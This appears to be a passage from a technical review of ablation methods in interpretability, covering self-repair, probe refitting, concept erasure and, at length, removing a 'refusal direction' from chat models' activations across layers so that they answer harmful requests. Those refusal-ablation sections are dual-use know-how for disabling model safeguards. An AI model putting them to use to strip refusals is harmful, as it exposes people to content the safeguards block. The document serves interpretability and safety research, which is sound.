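| Mistral-7B | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |

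Removing the signal raises each neuron's contribution, but all four neurons still oppose the right answer, so the apparent repair is only weaker opposition. The positive values after reversal can also occur without a backup. In the earlier example of erasure, N writes −0.7 times whatever P writes, so it would write +0.7x if P wrote −x. This kind of erasure is the special case of the dose law in which own_r is 0.

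Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that come after the core. They chose these from the weights alone, picking directions that raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity. Of the 81, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. This test is less strict than it sounds, because a direction passed if its slope differed reliably from zero, even if a straight line fitted poorly. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how they chose the directions.

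In a separate test, lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted 65–91% of the variance at ½ and −½, depending on the model, and typically missed by 9% of a direction's range. But joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments cut the squared error to about a quarter of the line's, and a quadratic curve cut it to about a sixth. The responses are therefore smooth and close to straight, with a slight but detectable bend. Beyond λ = −1 they flatten out.

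The slopes also seem to reflect the trained network and not just the experiment. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55–0.82. Alignment predicted the directions' contributions in the intact model about as well, so the relationship is not specific to the slopes. The models responded the same way before chat training.

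In the cases that Ahmad and colleagues audited, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, and in half of them it would have pushed the contribution in the wrong direction. This does not contradict the rough figure of 30%, because the audit covered one neuron in each of three models and used swapped values, which don't necessarily shorten the stream as a deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not apply to deletions.

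They also suggest that counterweights could explain why refusal partly returns after an ablation of the refusal direction, but they have not tested this.

### Switches and slopes

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail, whereas Ahmad and colleagues say the response was there all along. The table covers three hypothetical units that each respond to an earlier head, which normally adds 1 logit. It shows how much each unit adds as the head's signal weakens.

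| Signal remaining | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | −0.70 | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Backup that responds in proportion | 0 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Complete removal raises all three contributions by 0.70, so the standard measure of self-repair is the same in all three cases. Freezing the unit at its normal output does not distinguish them either, because it adds 0.70 to the loss each time. Gong and colleagues found that freezing the eight known backups after removing the name movers caused a drop of 0.57 logits. This shows that the response matters, but not what kind of response it is.

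The eraser is the only one of the three whose contribution is negative in the intact model, so measuring contributions there identifies it. Partially ablating the signal to different degrees then distinguishes the two backups, because one's contribution rises as soon as the signal weakens, while the other's stays flat until the signal falls below some threshold.

A straight line is therefore evidence against a switch, but not against a backup. In the model that Gong and colleagues construct for their proof, the backup supplies a share 1 − q of the signal, and q falls from 1 to 0 when the main heads are removed. If q can also take values in between, the backup's contribution grows in a straight line as the main heads weaken. The backup then follows the dose law exactly, even though it contributes nothing in the intact model.

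Some measured directions have a negative slope but still support the right answer. For one attention direction in Mistral, the fitted line gives a contribution of +0.22 in the intact model and +0.39 when the signal is reversed. Calling such a unit a "counterweight" is misleading if readers take that to mean it merely stops opposing something.

In the name task, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small and measured ten later heads from the known circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which lowers the correct name's logit, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next steepest. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

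Of the other three heads, two backups, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded, and head 11.10 had a curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues held 10.7 fixed along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight. Head 11.10 had apparently been receiving the signal largely through 10.7, so a curved response can come from an intermediate component.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of an influence that was already active. This is convincing for head 10.7 but less so for the backup name movers. As a group, those heads already supported the correct name before Gong and colleagues removed anything, and they supported it about three times as much afterwards. Less opposition alone cannot increase a total that is already positive, so at least some of these heads must have added support.

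The flat response of head 10.6 also conflicts with the experiments of Gong and colleagues, in which its contribution grew. They removed all three name movers, whereas Ahmad and colleagues left the third one free to respond. The result also depends on the reference value used to measure a contribution. With a different value, all ten heads had slopes that differed reliably from zero.

Neither work has yet ruled out switches. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a unit would contradict their account if it did not respond near the intact state and started to respond only under ablation. They tested just one dose between the intact model and complete removal of the signal. Their lines also describe averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements per model. If a unit switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each statement, the average could still look like a smooth slope.

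Gong and colleagues found that the backups responded more as they removed more of the name movers, but this result is ambiguous in the same way because they averaged over prompts and compared only a few steps. A better test would ablate the name movers by many small amounts, staying close to the intact state, and plot each prompt separately. It should also include the candidates that conditional co-ablation finds, since a selection based on vocabulary could miss a silent backup.

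### How the replacement value sets the dose

If the response depends on the dose, the choice of replacement value matters for self-repair as well as for the initial damage. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing a core activation with any value v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

In the earlier example, where the activations were 3 and 1, **zero ablation** gives λ = −2. This goes beyond removing the signal and pushes the neuron well past its value on the opposite statement. Zero is neutral only if the midpoint m is zero.

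**Mean ablation** is close to neutral on average if the reference set contains as many true statements as false ones. With a mean of 2.2, the dose in the example is 0.2. But if a neuron's activations on the two statements are 2.1 and 1.9, the same mean gives a dose of 2. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. In GPT-2 small, the dose was outside −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.6 and on 8% for name mover 9.9.

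The effect of resample ablation on such a task depends on chance. A replacement from a statement of the same kind gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while one from the opposite kind gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these uncontrolled doses cause some of the variation in self-repair that earlier work treated as noise. That is plausible for tasks with two clear alternatives, but Rushing and Nanda measured much of their variation on ordinary text, where no single contrast defines a dose.

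Replacement values also affect which heads look important. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads in GPT-2 small by ablating each one alone, the probability that a known backup ranked above another head was 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means. With conditional co-ablation, the probabilities were 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97. They used the same resampled value for a head before and after removing the name movers, so the growth they measured could not come from a different random draw.

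## Removing one direction at every layer, at some layers or at one

The main refusal experiment removes a direction at every point where a component could read it. This is the widest coverage possible when ablating a single direction, so the result does not show how much of that coverage is needed to produce the effect. Other experiments also remove one direction, but only in a band of layers, at a single layer or at a few token positions.

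### Refusal in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested open models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction along which the average activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. They then gave each model 100 other harmful requests, first with the model intact and then with that direction removed at every layer and token position.

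The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and the safety score is the share that a separate classifier judges to be safe. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores can differ because a model may answer harmlessly without refusing, for instance by correcting a false claim in the request.

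The reverse experiment used 100 harmless requests, which the models normally answer. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse these too.

A model might also stop refusing because the ablation damaged it generally. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning are evidence against this, since they fell by less than 1% on average. But Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on school maths problems, and all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on a test of truthfulness. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

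Ablating the direction seems to affect the decision to refuse and not just the wording. Some direction at the end of the network always controls the choice between two given tokens, so removing it could block only the words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers. They also found that Llama-3 8B could still repeat a typical refusal sentence on request after the ablation.

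They call their work an existence proof and warn that it may not extend to other models, especially larger ones. They also say that the meaning of the direction is unclear, since it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. One of their own results supports this doubt. They checked the base versions of four models, which have had no chat training and don't refuse, and found that harmful prompts already produced activations along the direction. So the direction probably represents something about the request at first, and chat training then connects it to refusal. Single-direction mediation can hold either way, because it is a claim about what the direction does, whatever it represents.

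### Is it this direction or any direction?

Arditi and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison. Winninger (2026) ran part of this control in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. Removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, complied about twice as often, so small models may be more fragile. Winninger intervened only at selected layers, so the random directions were removed at fewer layers than the refusal direction was in Arditi and colleagues' 2024 study.

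The same experiments also limit the 2024 claim, because removing a single direction of the kind Arditi and colleagues used hardly changed how often Qwen3 8B and 14B refused. Winninger attributes this to further refusal directions in larger models. The narrower coverage is another possible reason, and these models, unlike the earlier ones, reason at length before they answer.

Random directions are also a weak control, because removing one usually changes the activation very little. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-3 8B's, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. A direction along which two groups of prompts differ strongly may hold far more. A stricter control would remove a direction that holds as much of the activation as the refusal direction but concerns another topic. If the model still refused, we could be more confident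 that the content of the refusal direction matters, and not just how much its removal changes the activation.

The value that replaces the projection also matters. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that setting a projection to zero may produce an activation that is meaningless to the model. One model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, output nonsense after this ablation. Nonsense contains no refusal phrase, so the ablation would look successful on the refusal score alone. This is a good reason to use a second score and check other abilities, as Arditi and colleagues did.

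### Many heads write to one direction

Arditi and colleagues argued for a single refusal direction, and they also found that several components in Qwen 1.8B write to it. They projected each component's output onto the direction and picked out the eight heads that contributed most. These heads wrote much less along the direction on prompts where an added string of text stopped the model from refusing.

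*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a fuller count for one model, scoring each head by how specifically it writes to the refusal direction. The strongest head accounts for 11.7% of the total and the top ten for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. The MLPs contribute 38% of everything written along the direction at the position where the model decides whether to refuse. The ten strongest heads are in layers 11 to 16, and one of them writes against refusal.

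Heads supply about 62% of the signal. If each head's score is also its share of what the heads write, removing the strongest head would delete about 7% of the signal and removing the top ten would delete about 28%. Projecting out the direction everywhere deletes all of it. The rough estimates for heads assume that no other component responds to the removal, and self-repair could make the effect even smaller.

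*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar split between heads and MLPs. Heads that distinguish well between harmful and harmless prompts write most strongly to the refusal direction, while MLPs make smaller contributions across many layers. In Qwen3-4B, the MLPs in layers 12 and 14 write against refusal. Projecting out the direction removes these negative contributions along with the positive ones, whereas removing all the heads and MLPs that promote refusal would leave the negative contributions in place.

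The location of the heads differs between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studied a direction shared by refusals based on safety and refusals based on a lack of knowledge. The heads most aligned with it were in the last fifth of the network in a Llama and a Qwen model, but spread over much of the first 60% in a Gemma model. In all three, removing the top five heads lowered the projection onto the direction more than removing random heads did.

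This measures how much of the direction is present, not whether the model refuses. A head can write strongly along a direction at a layer where no later component uses it. To find where the signal matters, one has to remove it at some layers and leave it at others.

### Which layers does the removal have to cover?

*From Behavior to Mechanism* cites Arditi and colleagues to justify removing a direction at all 80 layers, but they did not compare removal at every layer with removal at one. Removing the direction at all 80 layers more than halved the behaviour, which had appeared in 21 of 50 completions in one run and 23 in the other. Without a comparison with removal at fewer layers, we cannot tell how many of the 80 mattered.

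Arditi and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to removing the direction at a single layer. They subtracted a fixed amount of it at one layer, equal to the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, rather than projecting it out. This reduced refusal about as much as removing the direction at every layer. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal score was 0.01 in both cases.

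Even if later layers rebuild most of the signal, this subtraction can succeed at a layer where a single projection would not, because the two can leave different amounts of the signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the projection onto the direction is normally 6 on harmful requests and −4 on harmless ones. Projecting out the direction moves harmful requests from 6 to 0. Subtracting the difference of 10 moves them to −4, so later layers would have to add 4 just to get back to zero.

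The subtraction also has a drawback, since it moves harmless requests from −4 to −14, far outside their usual range. In Llama-3 8B, the loss on text the model had written itself rose from 0.195 to 0.441 with the subtraction, but only to 0.213 with the projection. Intervening at many layers therefore has the advantage of making a milder change at each point, in addition to preventing later layers from restoring the signal.

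In a direct test on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the 13 models, removing the refusal direction from about layer 14 through the last of its 24 layers works about as well as removing it at every layer. Removing it only after about layer 17 has little effect. Removing it only at layers 14 to 17 is roughly as effective as removing it everywhere.

Layers 14 to 17 probably read the signal and convert it into another form that leads to a refusal. Removing the direction before layer 14 adds little, because a removal at layer 14 deletes whatever the earlier layers wrote. After layer 17, other components may still write along the direction, but refusal no longer depends on it. The direction is therefore necessary in only part of the network, and this model doesn't require removing it at every layer.

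The width of this band is uncertain and may differ between models. Informal tests on other Qwen models found that removing the direction at one to three layers had only a small effect, and that matching removal at every layer took seven or more. One would expect this if the components that write the direction are spread over several layers. In the model that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* analyses, for example, a single projection after layer 13 would delete what the heads in layers 11 to 13 wrote but not what the heads in layers 14 to 16 write afterwards. The signal could return without any component changing its behaviour, so the failure of a single projection is not evidence of self-repair.

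*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares removal at different depths in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. Removing a direction associated with harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9, but it did have an effect at layers 20 and 31. As fractions of the network's depth, these positions are broadly consistent with the results for Qwen 1.8B, though three depths are too few to show where the effect begins and ends.

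The effect also differed in kind at layer 31, where removing the direction led some answers to warn that the request was dangerous instead of declining in the first person. In the late layers, the direction may therefore serve partly to set the wording of a refusal. Counting phrases such as "I cannot" could then overstate the loss of refusal, because the count would miss refusals that were only reworded.

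The clearest comparison of wide and narrow removal comes from *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which studies how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. It replaces the projection onto one direction with its mean in each of 19 chat models and measures how much of the influence remains.

| What the ablation covers | Share of the influence that remains |
|---|---|
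| The direction, at every token position and every layer of a band | −3% to 15% |
| The direction, at the answer token and one layer | 16% to 88% |
| A random direction, at every token position and every layer of the band | 75% to 106% |

A broad removal makes the direction look almost entirely responsible for the influence in every model, while a narrow removal of the same direction makes it look hardly responsible in some. *Written Once, Read Differently* explains the weak effect of the narrow removal by timing. By the layer where the direction is removed, later token positions have already copied part of the signal, and deleting the original no longer affects the copy. A single removal would also fail if a later layer wrote the signal again, but that is a different mechanism. Because of these copies, removing the direction at all layers after a certain point would not be enough if the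 removal covered only the answer token.

A similar contrast appears when the unit is a set of attention links. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a model that often relies on a name as a shortcut, even when the experimenters have swapped the names. Blocking the links to the name in layer 16 alone lowered the rate of such answers by 41.2 points, more than blocking them in any other single layer but less than blocking them across a window of four layers. The paper concludes that the model reads the name redundantly and that each layer carries part of it. As with the name movers and their backups, separating these two claims requires comparing the effect of the window with the sum of the single-layer effects.

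### What happens when the removal skips layer 12

Another way to vary coverage is to remove a direction everywhere except at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a useful case because the most effective refusal direction comes from layer 12, and removing that layer's direction at layer 12 alone changes more answers than the same operation at any other layer. Three wider removals, tested on 100 harmful requests, gave these results:

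| Direction removed | Layers covered | Requests answered | Average refusal score from the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction from layer 12 | All 32 | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | All 32 | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction | All except layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

In the first column of results, removing the direction appears equally effective at every layer, at some layers or at one. The few apparent refusals were false positives from a keyword search, which had flagged words such as "cannot" in answers that complied. These results might seem to show that no single layer is necessary and that the layers carry refusal redundantly.

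This doesn't follow. The third removal doesn't intervene at layer 12, but the layer still runs and can write whatever it normally writes. The removal at layer 13 can then delete the result.

Suppose that only layer 12 writes the refusal signal, and that the model refuses only if layers 13 to 17 all read it. If the ablation skips layer 12, the signal reaches layer 13, but the next removal deletes it before layers 14 to 17 can read it, so the model does not refuse even though layer 12 is necessary. The experiment would therefore give the same result whether or not layer 12 is necessary.

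The result shows that the model cannot refuse when the signal gets past only one of the removal points. This is evidence about the layers that read the signal, and it fits the finding that several consecutive layers matter in Qwen 1.8B, but it reveals little about which layers produce the signal. Removing only what layer 12 writes along the direction, and leaving every other layer alone, would test whether layer 12 is necessary for producing the signal. Restoring layer 12's normal signal while removing every other layer's would test whether it is sufficient.

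The explanation requires the direction removed at layer 13 to overlap with what layer 12 leaves in the stream. This is likely because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so the average difference between harmful and harmless requests should change only gradually. But the overlap need not be perfect. A dot product of 0.9 between the directions at two adjacent layers would leave 19% of the signal in place, by the earlier formula for overlapping directions.

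Such leakage could explain why the scores in the last column differ so much. If they are log-odds that the answer begins with a refusal, as in Arditi and colleagues' scoring, −3.67 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5% and −0.98 to about 27%. Removing the same direction everywhere prevents any of it from returning, while removing a slightly different direction at each layer may leave part of the signal in place. Or the direction from layer 12 may be a better estimate of what the model uses. Under both ablations, the share of requests answered was too close to its maximum to reveal the difference.

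### When later layers compute the signal again

In an ordinary transformer, it is hard to tell whether later layers are restoring a deleted signal or adding what they would have added anyway. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times on each input, make it easier to follow what happens after a deletion. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied two of them: Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125, whose four-layer core Wang and Reid ran 16 times.

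For each word, they estimated which direction of change in the activations most increases the model's support for that word later on. They then removed the direction for the concept each question was about, at every token position in the middle layers of one or more loops. They counted only questions that the intact model had answered correctly. In a second version, they removed ten directions from each activation instead of one. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

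| Coverage | Ouro, one direction | Ouro, ten directions | Huginn, one direction | Huginn, ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tested stages | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| An earlier stage only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| The last stage only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Unrelated directions, all tested stages | 42 of 42 | 37 of 42 | 28 of 28 | 26 of 28 |

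A stage is one loop in Ouro and a group of repetitions in Huginn. In Ouro, the tested stages were loops 2 to 4, and the earlier stage was loop 2.

Removing a concept's direction in loop 2 changed none of Ouro's answers, so someone who tested only this loop would conclude that the concept had no role there. Removing the same concept in loop 4, the last loop, changed ten answers, nearly as many as removing it in all three loops. The important difference is that the two loops after loop 2 could restore the concept, while no loop follows loop 4.

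Wang and Reid observed the restoration more directly when they replaced a concept with another instead of deleting it. Replacing it in loops 2 to 4 changed the answer as intended in 73 of 192 trials, compared with 40 when they replaced it only in loop 2. In the trials where the loop 2 replacement failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 among all tokens by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, its median rank had fallen to 44 and the original answer was back in first place.

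Replacing the concept only in loop 4 was not much better, with 48 successes, because the original answer already ranked first when loop 4 began and the replacement was usually too weak to displace it. A narrow intervention can therefore fail by coming too early, so that later layers undo it, or too late, after the model has determined its answer. In an ordinary transformer, an intervention on a band of layers can likewise end too early or start too late.

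Wang and Reid say that the later loops derive the concept again from the rest of the context. This may or may not be self-repair. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of each loop to predict the next token, and the next loop converts that state back into its own internal form. A later loop may compute the concept every time, even if it wasn't deleted earlier. To show self-repair, one would need evidence that the later loops write more of the concept after the ablation than in the intact model.

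This recovery has limits, since only 6 of Ouro's 42 answers survived the removal of ten directions in loop 2. The number of directions doesn't fully explain the loss, because 37 answers survived the removal of ten random directions in all three loops.

But the two ablations differ in more than the number of directions. The single direction belonged to one concept and came from the question. For each layer and token position, Wang and Reid chose the ten word directions that together best reproduced the activation there. Removing them therefore deleted much of what was identifiable in each activation, possibly including other facts needed to derive the concept again. The fall from 42 to 6 shows that a null result from removing one direction can greatly understate how much the model depends on that part of the network, but not that Ouro stores the one concept along ten directions.

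Huginn, by contrast, kept 27 of 28 answers even after Wang and Reid removed ten directions in an earlier stage. This may be because Huginn feeds the original input back into its core on every repetition, so it can recompute what it has lost even if little remains in the stream. In both models, the last stage determined whether answers survived.

### Token positions and sentiment at commas

A removal also has to cover the right token positions. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* with a direction that separates positive from negative sentiment. Pythia-2.8B classified one-sentence film reviews. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the intact model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

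| What the ablation removes | Fall in accuracy | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, every token and layer | 38 points | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18 points | 18% |
| The whole activation, commas only | 19 points | 17% |
| Random directions, every token | under 1 point | under 1% |

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the loss of 18 points shows that the model collects information about the preceding words at commas and uses it later. Tigges and colleagues call this summarization, and conclude that nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect passes through the commas. That holds for accuracy, which drops 18 points when the direction is removed at commas and 38 when it is removed at every token. For the logit difference, the share is only about a quarter.

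The second and third rows differ in the unit ablated but use the same token positions. Replacing the whole activation at the commas with its mean did almost exactly as much damage as removing one direction there, so for this task, nearly everything useful at the commas seems to lie along the sentiment direction. The first two rows use the same unit but differ in coverage, and the loss of accuracy in one is more than double that in the other. In this experiment, coverage made far more difference than the choice between one direction and the whole activation.

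Even after the widest removal, accuracy was 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the model kept roughly a quarter of its ability above chance. The sentiment direction is therefore important but not strictly necessary, unlike the refusal direction in models where removing it almost eliminates refusal.

Another experiment shows how the model divides the information between words and commas. Tigges and colleagues gave the model short stories in which one person likes parties and another hates them, and had it predict how one of the two would feel about an invitation. They replaced what attention heads read from part of a story with what the heads would read from a version with the opposite preference. They held the attention weights fixed so that attention could not shift away from the altered tokens.

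Replacing the whole phrase, including its comma, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%. The two smaller effects add up to the larger one, so the commas contribute separately from the words, and there is no sign that either part becomes more important when the other is missing. But the attention weights were fixed, so the experiment would have missed any compensation that depends on a head attending to a different token.

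The division also depends on the text. When Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant words after each statement of preference, the full stops became more important relative to the phrases before them. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases when nothing was inserted, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens were. An ablation that covers only the words expressing a sentiment would therefore make the model seem to depend less on those words in longer texts, when it has moved more of the same information to another position.

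## Testing whether the information survives the ablation

A model that stops refusing after an ablation behaves the same whether it can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones or still tells them apart in a form that no longer leads to a refusal.

Researchers usually test whether activations contain some piece of information by training a probe on them. To test whether the information survived an ablation, they can train a new probe on the ablated activations. *Refit the Probe* recommends doing this before drawing any conclusion from the ablation.

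### A value written twice

Its main example is a layer with two coordinates that both hold the same value y, which is 0 or 1, so h = (y, y). A probe trained to predict y happens to use only the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction leaves h' = (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can recover y from the second coordinate. The removal's effect on the model depends on which coordinate its later layers use.

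| Later layers read | New probe | Model's accuracy | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | Succeeds | Collapses | The model needs y |
| The second coordinate | Succeeds | Unchanged | The model does not use y |

The second conclusion is false, since the model does use y. The first is true here, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because y was available throughout. The collapse shows only that the model depends on one of the two places that hold y.

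A behaviour can therefore depend on a single direction even when the information also exists along other directions. Single-direction mediation is a claim about the behaviour, so finding that the information survives the ablation does not refute it.

### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* trained small four-layer models on three tasks in which the hidden value is known exactly. In the parity task, the model reads zeros and ones and outputs, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, it tracks the combined effect of successive rearrangements of three objects. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are open. The models were a transformer and four designs that update a running state instead of using attention (Mamba, Mamba-2, an LSTM and a GRU). Training each design four times on each task produced 60 models.

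In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The two exceptions were both Mamba models trained on parity, and accuracy changed substantially in only one of them. In the transformer's first layer, accuracy on the bracket task was 1.000 before and after the ablation. In Mamba's last layer, accuracy on parity went from 0.987 to 0.988.

The models' own accuracy varied more. Removing the probe's direction reduced the transformer's accuracy on brackets by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the answer perfectly. The reported losses on parity and permutations were at most 4.9%, but an appendix gives losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. These figures are hard to reconcile.

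The study also ran a version of the stricter control that the refusal experiments lacked, removing random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. This eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, so the amount of variation deleted does not by itself explain the damage from removing the probe's direction.

### Iterative nullspace projection

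If one direction is not enough, a researcher can keep removing more. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a procedure for this, called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common answer.

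The projection P₀ removes the first probe's direction, P₁ removes the second's, and so on, so the whole procedure multiplies each activation by P = P_m … P₁P₀. In the example, the first round turns (y, y) into (0, y), and the second turns (0, y) into (0, 0). The researcher then removes all these directions from the running model and measures how well it does the task.

The procedure can remove a large part of the activation, which would hurt accuracy whatever that part contained. In a model with 128 dimensions, for example, 100 random directions hold on average 78% of an activation's squared length. The loss is therefore meaningful only when compared with the loss from removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. In the table, a loss of 100% means that the model's accuracy fell to chance.

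| Model and task | Directions removed | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, brackets | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| Small Mamba-2, parity | 66 on average | 97% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 on average | 71% | 2% |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 on average | 89% | 1% |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 | 92% | 42% |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 256 | 71% | 10% |

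The study fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the same tasks. On parity, erasure removed 0.71 of Pythia's accuracy above chance and 0.89 of Mamba's, while erasing random subspaces removed less than 0.03. These are averages over four runs that varied widely, especially for Pythia. The erasure was also incomplete in most runs, because new probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs on the two tasks before the erasure reached its limit of 256 directions.

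*Refit the Probe* concludes that representations that had looked inert carry most of the task. For parity, this is less surprising than it sounds, because the ablations were mostly in or near the last layer, and a model's output layer is also a linear readout of the value the probes predict. If no linear probe can recover the value there, the output layer will usually fail too.

The bracket result for the small transformer is better evidence because it comes from the first of four layers, so the three later layers could have used any information that remained. The four heads in that first layer spread their attention over the open brackets almost identically, from which the study infers that no single head is necessary, though it didn't ablate the heads to check. If the inference is right, the heads are redundant but the subspace they write to is not. However, that subspace takes up a quarter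 of the layer's dimensions, much more than one direction.

### When one direction is enough

Iterative projection can remove more directions than erasure requires. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, for the convex losses normally used to train probes, linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. The "if" direction holds because, under a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average activation. When all classes have the same average, the probe's output at that average is also the same for every class, so the probe can't beat a constant guess.

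With two classes, projecting out the difference between the class averages makes the averages equal, so removing that one direction is enough. In the example, the averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the difference points along (0.71, 0.71). Projecting it out turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which deletes both copies. Projecting out the probe's direction left one copy behind because the probe had used only one coordinate.

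*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this single projection with 35 rounds of iterative projection for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and changed the rest of the vectors less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random projections did more damage than iterative projection in two of three cases, so by that control the model would have appeared not to use the property. This did not happen with the mean difference or with LEACE, which makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents every linear probe from detecting the property.

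All of these methods can miss information in a nonlinear form. Suppose a layer writes (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often when the answer is yes, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often when it is no. The average is (0, 0) for both answers, so an ordinary linear probe learns nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and a later MLP could compute something similar.

Information can also survive erasure in trained networks. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found in an image model that projecting out a concept, or applying LEACE, can leave information that a quadratic probe recovers. *Refit the Probe* trained small neural networks as probes, and they barely outperformed linear ones at the layers it focused on. But it used intact activations for this comparison, so the result doesn't show what remained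 after the erasure.

After 23 directions were removed from the last layer of one Mamba model, new linear probes for parity scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, yet the model still did the task as well as before. A nonlinear step between that layer and the output, such as normalization, may have made parity linearly readable again. Erasing nonlinear information as well tends to remove more of the activation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

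### Amnesic probing and recovery in later layers

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues were the first to use iterative projection to test whether a language model uses a property (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020). They studied BERT, an older model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They removed grammatical properties from its last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the version below, the input included the word BERT had to predict.

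| Property removed | Directions removed, of 768 | Accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech clearly matters at this layer. The start of a phrase doesn't seem to matter, although a probe could detect it with 85% accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer would be right 59% of the time. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed nearly the whole activation.

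Elazar and colleagues ran a second control to check whether the projection also deletes other properties that correlate with the target. They gave the model the correct label for the deleted property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech, to 97.3%, but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case the projection must have deleted something else as well.

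They also removed properties from earlier layers and trained new probes on later layers. When the model could see the word and they removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. Removing it from the second half of the network lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden, removing part of speech from the second layer reduced later probes to 33 to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common class.

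The difference may arise because a visible word largely reveals its own part of speech, so later layers can recompute it, much as later loops restored a deleted concept in looped transformers. But later layers could also be converting information that survived in nonlinear form into linear form, or copying it from special tokens that Elazar and colleagues left unchanged. A successful probe at a later layer shows that the information is present there, but not how it got there.

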